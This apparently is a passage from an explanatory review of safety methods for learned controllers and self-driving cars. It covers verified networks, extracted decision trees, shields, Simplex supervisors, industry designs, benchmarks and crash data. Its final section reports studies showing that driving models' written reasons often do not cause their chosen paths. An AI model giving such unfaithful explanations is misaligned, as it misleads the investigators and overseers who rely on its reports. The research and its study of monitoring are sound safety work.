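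An existing proof about motion can provide the invariant. *Vancomycert* (2026) describes a method called VerSAILLE, which starts from a set of control rules already proved safe in KeYmaera X. In the cruise-control proof, for example, a moving car must brake at b or more whenever the gap is too short. An engineer would only need to prove that the network obeys this rule for every gap and speed, because the collision proof covers everything that follows. The check concerns one decision at a time, so errors don't build up over many steps. Researchers have demonstrated VerSAILLE on aircraft collision avoidance.

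Like proofs from hybrid methods, these proofs can establish □¬bad for the modelled physics. But the benchmark networks receive the state as numbers, and a network that works from camera images would reintroduce the errors of learned perception. Akinwande and colleagues also check the system only at discrete time steps, so their proofs don't rule out a collision between steps.

Keeping the network small enough to verify may reduce its performance. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) reports that this kind of analysis is limited to networks with hundreds of neurons and that directly verifying planners with millions is intractable. In its method, a large planner proposes a path and a small, verified controller follows it. The safety calculation covers the vehicle's motion around that path, which can be hundreds of steps long, but doesn't explain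 why the planner proposed it.

### Extracting a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of tests, such as "is the nearest target within 3 squares?", that ends in an action. Farooq and Iqbal extracted trees from their drones' networks in four steps:

1. They ran the trained drones 1,000 times and recorded 100,000 pairs of a situation and the action chosen.
2. They fitted a tree to these pairs for each drone.
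3. They translated the trees into a model for PRISM.
4. They checked 18 properties, including the probability of a collision.

With five drones, the trees chose the same action as the networks in 97.9% of new situations. The checks took 52 minutes, and the model met 16 of the 18 requirements. PRISM calculated a 0.3% probability of a collision in a run of up to 200 steps, below the 1% limit.

Farooq and Iqbal want to use this result as evidence about the original networks. A disagreement rate of 2.1% means that a drone's tree and network differ about four times in a 200-step run. In the worst case, any of these differences could cause a crash. With H for the number of steps and ε for the disagreement rate, their limit on the network's collision probability is:

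p<sub>network</sub> ≤ p<sub>tree</sub> + Hε = 0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2

A probability can't exceed 1 anyway, so this limit is useless, as they acknowledge. To guarantee a collision probability below 1% this way, a tree would have to agree with its network about 99.997% of the time.

They therefore simulated the networks 10,000 times and found collisions in 0.2% of runs. The networks did better than the trees on all six properties compared. This is encouraging, but the networks' simulation results would have been the same without the trees.

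If the drones used the trees instead, the checks would at least apply to the program making the decisions. The drones would perform somewhat worse, since the trees capture all three targets in 43.8% of runs, compared with 48.2% for the networks. The paper also gives a task success rate of 73.8% for the networks, without explaining the difference. Even for the trees, the 0.3% is an estimate and not a guaranteed limit, because the PRISM model is kept small by covering two drones at a time and representing the others with statistics from simulated runs.

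Each tree has about 1,800 tests, but no decision uses more than 15 of them. An engineer can therefore read the reason for one choice but can't easily understand the whole policy. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, say that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably. Their method shrinks a tree one edit at a time. It reruns the policy after each edit and keeps the edit only if a statistical test shows that the result is not unacceptably worse.

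A test that measures only average reward can miss a loss of safety. Suppose an edit to the drones' trees raised the chance of a single collision from 0.3% to 3%. The average reward would fall by only about 0.03 points, when a successful mission earns around 130. The test would probably accept the edit, so an engineer would also need to repeat the safety check.

### Filtering the actions of an unverified policy

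A shield restricts a system's actions without any analysis of the network. According to *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the user supplies a safety requirement, the highest acceptable risk and a model of the features that matter for safety. Before the system starts work, a tool calculates the risk of each action in each state of the model. During operation, the shield allows only actions with an acceptable risk.

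Suppose a delivery robot can move up, down, left or right on this floor:

```
       1       2       3       4
A    floor   floor   floor   floor
B    floor   belt >  belt >  STAIRS
C    floor   floor   floor   floor
```

The conveyor belt carries the robot one square to the right at each step, whatever the robot does. The tool works backwards from the stairs at B4. B3 is unsafe because the belt leads from there to B4, and B2 is unsafe because the belt leads to B3. The shield must therefore block every move that enters one of these three squares:

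| Robot's position | Move that the shield removes |
|---|---|
| A2, A3 or A4 | Down |
| B1 | Right |
| C2, C3 or C4 | Up |

This removes 7 of the 23 possible moves from the safe squares. A filter that checked only one step ahead would block the moves from A4 and C4 onto the stairs, but would let the robot step from A2 onto the belt, where no later action could save it.

Every safe square still has at least one permitted move, and every permitted move leads to another safe square. A robot that starts on a safe square therefore never reaches the stairs, even if the network chooses moves at random. The proof holds for a network of any size and doesn't need repeating when engineers retrain the network, but it depends on the map and on the robot correctly identifying its square.

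The shield's own model can become too large. One robot has 12 possible positions here, but ten robots have about 62 billion combinations of positions. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) proposes making shielding scale better by dividing the model into connected parts that a computer can process in parallel.

Suppose the robot is at A3 with a parcel for C3. The permitted route goes around the belt through column 1 and takes six moves. At night, when the belt is off, the robot could safely cross it in two. But if the belt is always on in the shield's model, the robot still has to take the six-move route.

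The robot could also get stuck. A network trained without the shield may propose "down" at A3 every time. If the shield replaces each unsafe move with standing still, the robot stays there forever, satisfying the safety requirement but never delivering the parcel.

Pre-shielding, which offers the network only permitted actions, prevents this particular loop. Post-shielding instead checks the action after the network has chosen it. If the shield is also present during training, the network can learn the longer route. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) therefore measures the performance of the learned policy and the shield together. The method starts with a small set of states considered safe and enlarges it as data arrive, but only if the larger set passes a test on separate data. This can make a cautious shield less restrictive over time.

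A shield that allows no risk may be impractical. If the robot had a one-in-a-thousand chance of slipping onto the belt whenever it moved along row A, such a shield would have to close most of that row. Someone has to decide how much risk to accept, because the proof doesn't determine it.

The Simplex architecture transfers control instead of correcting single actions. A monitor switches between a high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, and a verified safe controller. In the cruise-control example, a network could drive while the gap was longer than the collision proof requires, and the safe controller would brake otherwise.

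The switch has to happen while the safe controller can still prevent an accident, which is at a gap of 55 metres for the two cars in the earlier calculation. Switching early reduces performance because the following car often brakes when the lead car was not going to stop suddenly.

### Can anyone say why the robot turned left?

Suppose the delivery robot is at A3 and moves left. The explanation available to an investigator depends on the design:

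| Design | Available explanation | What remains unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| BDI agent with a learned choice of plan | The robot's beliefs, its goal and the guard of the plan it followed | Why the network preferred this plan to another permitted one |
| Verified network | The proof that the network's choices are safe for the modelled states and duration | Why it chose left |
| Decision tree that controls the robot | The tests that led to "left" | Why training produced those tests |
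| Network with an extracted tree | Tests that usually predict the network's choice | Whether the network chose left for the same reason |
| Network with a shield | "Down" was too dangerous | Why it chose left and not right |

A language model could add a written justification for its plan, but the justification may not describe what led to the choice.

Fisher, Dennis and their colleagues originally wanted to show that a system never knowingly chooses a bad option. This is hard to state for an ordinary network because it has no separate store of beliefs to inspect. A shield gives part of this guarantee, since the whole system never takes an action that the shield's model marks as too risky. If the network proposes the belt a thousand times a day, the shield blocks it every time, and engineers could see from a log of those proposals that the network needs more training.

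The missing reasons matter most when a choice causes harm that the shield's model leaves out. For example, a hospital robot might always deliver to one ward last. If the robot never risks a collision, a shield that models only collisions won't intervene. An engineer could look for the cause in the beliefs and guards behind each delivery if the robot were a BDI agent, but would have to run experiments on a shielded network to find out which inputs put that ward last.

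## Do end-to-end driving systems defeat the case for a separate decision layer?

Tesla's cars have no component that a Gwendolen agent could replace. In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Ashok Elluswamy (2025), who leads the company's AI team, describes a single neural network that takes in camera video and other sensor data and produces the next control action. This is an end-to-end policy: engineers train the whole system together to turn sensor data into a path or control commands.

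Whether end-to-end cars defeat the case for a separate decision layer depends on why an engineer wants one. The reason might be to make the car drive better, to make a proof about its decisions possible, or to let an investigator find out why the car did something. A fleet of end-to-end cars that drove superbly would refute only the claim that the layer is needed for better driving.

### The objection

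Tesla used to build separate modules because they were easier to debug. One of Elluswamy's reasons for abandoning them is that the interface between perception and planning loses information. Suppose a network gives a 60% probability that a shape at the kerb is a child. An agent whose only percept is `pedestrian_present` either receives that percept or receives nothing, while a planner that received the probability could slow down a little. An engineer could add the percept `possible_pedestrian`, but AJPF's search grows quickly with every extra percept.

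Joint training also improves perception most where its mistakes affect the driving, because it adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in the final action. When a perception module is trained alone, errors about a parked car across the street may count as much as errors about one straight ahead.

The most serious problem for a decision layer is that many driving decisions aren't choices between a few options. In one of Elluswamy's examples, a puddle covers the car's side of a two-way road, and the car can drive through it or go around it in the oncoming lane. The right choice depends on the puddle, the view ahead and the traffic, and he argues that nobody can write this trade-off down well. Other decisions, such as how early to brake for an obstacle, are matters of degree. In a later talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, Elluswamy (2026) says that driving is full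 of small value judgements like these.

In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues cite Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" from the history of AI, that methods that scale well with data and computing power tend to beat those that rely on human knowledge. If that holds for driving, hand-written plans will fall behind however well they work today. They warn that the growing complexity that made learned robots viable also seems to limit how much confidence anyone can have in them.

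### What the companies build

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also relies on learning. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with three main parts. The first quickly combines camera, lidar and radar data. The second, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The third, a "world decoder", uses the output of the other two to predict what other road users will do and to generate the car's path.

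Waymo trains these parts together, so its system is end-to-end in that sense. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov as saying that a system can have modules and still learn end to end. But Waymo's model also produces an explicit list of objects, their attributes and the road layout, and a separate layer in the car checks each path before the car follows it.

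Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this validation layer non-negotiable. The layer checks paths against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo also describes it as "AI-based", so it isn't the small, readable program that Fisher and Dennis have in mind, and neither post mentions a formal proof about it. The world decoder supplies both the paths and signals for validating them, according to the 2025 post, so if the decoder misses a cyclist, the checker may miss her too.

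Tesla runs a copy of its network on each of two chips, and the copies cross-check each other. This protects the car if a chip fails, but offers little protection against a mistake that both copies learned in training. Elluswamy mentions no separate rule layer in either talk.

Wayve, a British company, also trains one large model for the whole driving task. Understanding AI found a "safety expert sub-system" in the company's diagram, but no details of how it works.

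NVIDIA sells carmakers both designs in one product. An end-to-end system uses Alpamayo, a vision-language-action model, to produce a path from images and text, and a safety-certified perception and planning system runs beside it. NVIDIA calls the latter a "parallel classical safety stack". The Mercedes-Benz CLA uses both systems. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* reports that NVIDIA's chief executive listed a "policy and safety evaluator" among the parts.

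Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, seems to have kept a modular design and put end-to-end networks inside some of the modules. This account comes from a discussion forum post, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"* (2025), so it is weak evidence by itself. But it fits the company's history, because Mobileye researchers published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a safe-distance model, in 2017.

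Developers have moved toward learned driving, as the objection says, but several have kept a separate check. Their choice doesn't show that the check is necessary. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems couldn't meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Waymo's post gives no test results to support this, and Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends would favour a company with its head start.

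### Rules and learning on the same benchmark

Researchers can compare planners more directly on nuPlan, a benchmark with 1,300 hours of recorded driving and a simulator. In an open-loop test, a planner only predicts what the recorded driver did next. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car follows the planner's path, so a small error changes the situation the planner faces a moment later.

*Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023) reported that a rule-based method more than twenty years old beat the best learned planners in closed loop. A hybrid of rules and learning won that year's nuPlan challenge against 24 other entries.

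One of the rule-based planners may have an unfair advantage in the simulator. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the benchmark, explains that the simulator's reactive traffic uses a model similar to that planner. The other cars therefore behave much as the planner assumes.

The planner to beat has been PDM-Closed. As *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) describes it, the planner:

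1. predicts that everyone else will keep the same velocity for four seconds;
2. generates 15 ways of following the road at different target speeds;
3. scores them for traffic rules, progress and comfort;
4. follows the best one.

A planner that can't change lanes still scores 92.8 out of 100 on nuPlan's usual closed-loop test, and learned planners now score almost as high. In the table, the learned planners' results come from *G2DP* (2026). The result for a textbook lattice planner, which picks from a grid of candidate paths, comes from *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026).

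| Planner | Type | Usual test, recorded traffic | Hard test, reactive traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice planner | Rules | 90.0 | 79.3 |
| Flow Planner | Learned | 90.4 | 70.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 89.9 | 69.2 |
| PlanTF | Learned | 84.3 | 61.6 |

The hard test consists of scenarios that are difficult for PDM-Closed, so it is biased against that planner. It doesn't have this bias against the learned planners, although the reactive traffic may still favour rule-based planning.

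*Mosaic* (2026) reports that adding a rule-based component to learned planners raises their scores substantially, and calls hybrids the most effective planners on nuPlan. Rule-based planners have improved too. *RAD-LAD* (2026) describes one that replans its route and clearly outperforms PDM-Closed. This suggests that some of PDM-Closed's failures in unusual situations come from its design, such as its inability to change lanes, rather than from the use of rules.

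These scores don't test the claim that interfaces lose information, because nuPlan gives every planner a correct list of the objects around it. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* includes a more relevant experiment, which keeps the perception part of UniAD, a research system that learns perception and planning together, and replaces only the planner. In HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator, UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 and the best textbook planner scored 41.8. For this system, the better planner raised the score by more than any information lost at the hand-designed interface lowered it.

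UniAD dates from 2023, and commercial systems have far more data, but researchers can't run the same experiment on Tesla's or Waymo's software. The textbook planner that did best in HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on nuPlan's usual test, so it's hard to know which rule-based planner will do well without testing it. A planner that picks a path also does only part of what a BDI agent does. These comparisons show that rules can still improve driving in open research systems, which gives some support to the claim about better driving, but they provide no evidence about proof or explanation.

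### Crash rates

Kusano and colleagues (2025), many of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million driverless miles with human crash rates in the same areas. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured a pedestrian and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. A 2024 study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo used liability claims instead. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had two bodily injury claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers.

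Tesla's Elluswamy says that driving with the company's Full Self-Driving software is twice as safe as driving a Tesla manually with its active safety features on, based on more than 10 billion miles. The figure is Tesla's own, and a person was supervising for most of those miles, so it measures the software and the driver together. Drivers also choose when to switch the software on and may avoid it in conditions they find difficult.

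These comparisons test whole systems, so they don't show how much the validation layer contributes to Waymo's low crash rate. Waymo's cars also have lidar, radar, detailed maps and remote staff, and they operate in areas the company has selected. An engineer could measure the layer's contribution by running the same software through the same simulated journeys with the layer on and off, and counting the crashes. No developer seems to have published such a test.

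For common injuries, the statistical evidence about Waymo is already stronger than anything AJPF could provide, because a proof that is relative to an agent's beliefs gives no crash rate. Statistical evidence is harder to gather for rare outcomes such as deaths. In the United States, about 1.2 people die per 100 million miles driven. A fleet would have to drive about 250 million miles without any death before an engineer could be 95% confident that its death rate was lower than that.

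Waymo had driven more than 200 million miles by August 2026, but with many versions of its software. After each major change, an engineer has to argue that the earlier miles still count as evidence. Waymo (2025) has published its criteria for judging whether its system is safe enough. An engineer can repeat a proof about a small agent within hours of a change, but the proof covers only the agent, while the miles test the whole system.

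### Broken rules

A car can also repeatedly break a particular rule without this showing in its crash rate. In December 2025, Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because their software could drive past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 such cases since the start of the school year, at least five of them after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo reported no injuries, so none of these cases would appear in a count of injury crashes.

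Two months earlier, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration had opened an investigation into Full Self-Driving that covered about 2.9 million Teslas. The agency listed 58 reports of traffic violations, with 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Some cars had reportedly failed to stay stopped at a red light, and others had entered oncoming lanes. In some cases, the car's display had reportedly shown the wrong state of the traffic light.

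These cases don't show which design follows the law better. Neither count comes with the number of opportunities to break the rule, and the Teslas in the investigation had a driver who was supposed to intervene. Elluswamy's 2026 talk includes a video of a driverless Tesla waiting correctly for a school bus, but one success doesn't give a failure rate either.

The Waymo case does show that a separate layer which checks traffic laws isn't enough by itself. The cameras may have missed the bus's stop arm, the rule may have been wrong, or the layer may have lost track of a bus that it had already recognised. A proof about a decision layer would help with the last two. For a Gwendolen agent, an engineer could require:

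□(A pass_bus → B bus_signals_off)

The belief `bus_signals_off` should come only from seeing the bus with its lights off. AJPF could then find any plan that lets the car set off without that belief. It couldn't detect a camera that reports flashing lights as off, or help if the engineer had forgotten school buses.

Tesla's reported red-light violations can be divided in the same way. If the display showed green while the light was red, perception was probably wrong, and a correct agent would have made the same mistake. If the display showed red and the car drove through it, a verified decision layer should have stopped the car.

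### Keeping the layer as a supervisor

The puddle example is much less of a problem if the decision layer doesn't have to choose the path. The network can weigh the puddle against the oncoming lane, while the agent enforces a simple condition:

□(A enter_oncoming_lane → B oncoming_clear)

AJPF can check this for every path the network might propose, because the agent's decision depends only on whether the path enters the lane. This is the governor Fisher described, and it works much like a shield. The network still makes the value judgement, but the condition that must hold in every case is written in a program people can read.

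In their agenda for systems that use foundation models, Zheng and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, the Simplex architecture with a verified controller as the fallback. In the agenda for embodied AI, they reject verification of the whole system as computationally intractable and would use symbolic descriptions of the scene as the interface. This answers the objection about lost information fairly well, because the network can keep all its internal detail for driving and pass a simpler description to the checker.

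A supervisor needs a memory, though. Suppose a car stops for a school bus and a lorry then hides the stop arm. A checker that examines only the next few seconds of each path may allow the car to move forward. An agent that keeps the belief `bus_loading` until it detects the lights going off would keep the car stopped. Many road rules depend on earlier events, such as the order of arrival at some junctions, and BDI programs can represent these events easily.

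A supervisor also can't supply skill that the network lacks. Elluswamy describes a case in which a car ahead of a Tesla lost control on a slippery road. The car was moving out of the Tesla's lane but was about to hit a barrier and bounce back. The Tesla braked at roughly 4 m/s² before the other car reached the barrier. A checker that relied on the other car's current direction would have let the Tesla continue at speed. Rules can set a minimum standard, but the early braking has to come from the network or from a much better model of what happens next.

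Combining rules with a network isn't enough if the network takes over at the wrong moment. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* presents a hybrid in which the rule-based planner PDM-Closed normally drives, and a learned policy takes over when all 15 of the planner's proposals would crash, leave the road or make no progress. This makes sense because PDM-Closed can't change lanes and would otherwise get stuck. But it is the reverse of the Simplex architecture, because the network gets control when the rules produce no acceptable option, and a proof about PDM-Closed would not cover those situations.

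### Can a written reason stand in for a belief?

Some learned driving systems output reasons for their actions. Before Alpamayo produces a path, it generates a sentence such as "Nudge right due to the stopped truck blocking the left side of our lane". An investigator might hope to read this sentence as a statement of the agent's belief and intention.

In a Gwendolen plan, a belief in the guard affects the action by design, but Alpamayo's design does not guarantee that its sentence affects the path. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the component that generates the path can use the model's internal values for the camera images and the car's recent motion, as well as for the sentence. The path could therefore come from the images alone. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that in some designs the text may be a rationalisation with no causal link to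 the decision.

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models by editing their text. For each scene, they:

1. let the model write its reasoning and plan a path;
2. changed the text, for example from "stop" to "proceed", and left the images alone;
3. had the model plan a new path from the edited text;
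4. measured how far the path moved, and subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording.

They compared this movement with the effect of blanking the cameras. The first two rows of the table give the movement as a percentage of that effect. AutoVLA's figures come from one of the two datasets they tested it on.

| Test | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the meaning of the text | 0.5–8% | 14–19% |
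| Delete the text or replace it with filler | 17–19% | 0.2–3% |
| Path ends on the side that the text states | 187 of 202 scenes | 71 of 155 scenes |

Neither AutoVLA's text nor Alpamayo-1.5's works like a guard. AutoVLA's text predicts the car's direction well, but editing the text has little effect on that direction. Editing Alpamayo-1.5's text has more effect, but the unedited text predicts the direction no better than chance.

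The result for direction may understate Alpamayo's performance. Manalu and colleagues checked whether each path ended to the left or right. If the road curves right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up on the right. AutoVLA's left and right paths ended about 7 metres apart, so its statements may have been mostly about turns, which are easier to detect.

A small effect from edited text isn't necessarily dangerous either. If someone changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear", a good driving system should rely on the cameras. But a system that ignores false reasons because it relies on the images may also ignore its own true reasons.

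*CausalDriveBench* (2026) reports an even weaker link between the stated reason and the car's path. It gave models reasons for emergency braking, for turning and for hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical whenever the model had the images or the car's recent motion. The stated reason had no measurable influence for Alpamayo-1.5, whereas Manalu and colleagues found a modest one. The size of the effect evidently depends on the test, but neither result justifies treating the stated reason as the cause of the action.

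Training might strengthen the link between a model's stated reasoning and its driving, but it can also improve the driving alone. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola et al., 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves performance from reasoning that reflects how the model reached its decision. In the 200 scenes examined, further training often improved Alpamayo's paths even when its reasoning stayed the same or got worse.

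Foutter and colleagues then trained a planner with a critic that rewards text for matching the scene, the other steps and the action. The planner's faithfulness score was 4% higher than with the leading method that rewards agreement between text and action, and 18% higher than with training on path errors alone. It also responded 1.6 times as well as a leading model to rare, artificially altered scenes. But the critic measures consistency, and although they show that a fully faithful model must be consistent, they acknowledge that a consistent model may still compute its path in a way its text doesn't describe.

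The same question applies to Tesla's extra outputs. Its network can report vehicles, traffic lights and road edges, and Elluswamy says these outputs help engineers debug it and provide some guarantees about safety. He also calls them auxiliary, because only the control action matters in the car. The network could report a red light correctly while the car still drove through it. To show that what the network reports affects how the car drives, an engineer would have to change the network's internal representation of the light and see whether the car's action changed. Neither talk describes such an experiment.

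Extra outputs are more useful if a supervisor acts on them. Suppose a small agent blocks every path through a junction while the network reports a red light. The report then affects the car by design, whether or not the network uses it to drive, and AJPF can check the agent's behaviour under both red and green reports. After an incident, the log would show why the agent had stopped the car, but not why the network had chosen a path through the junction.
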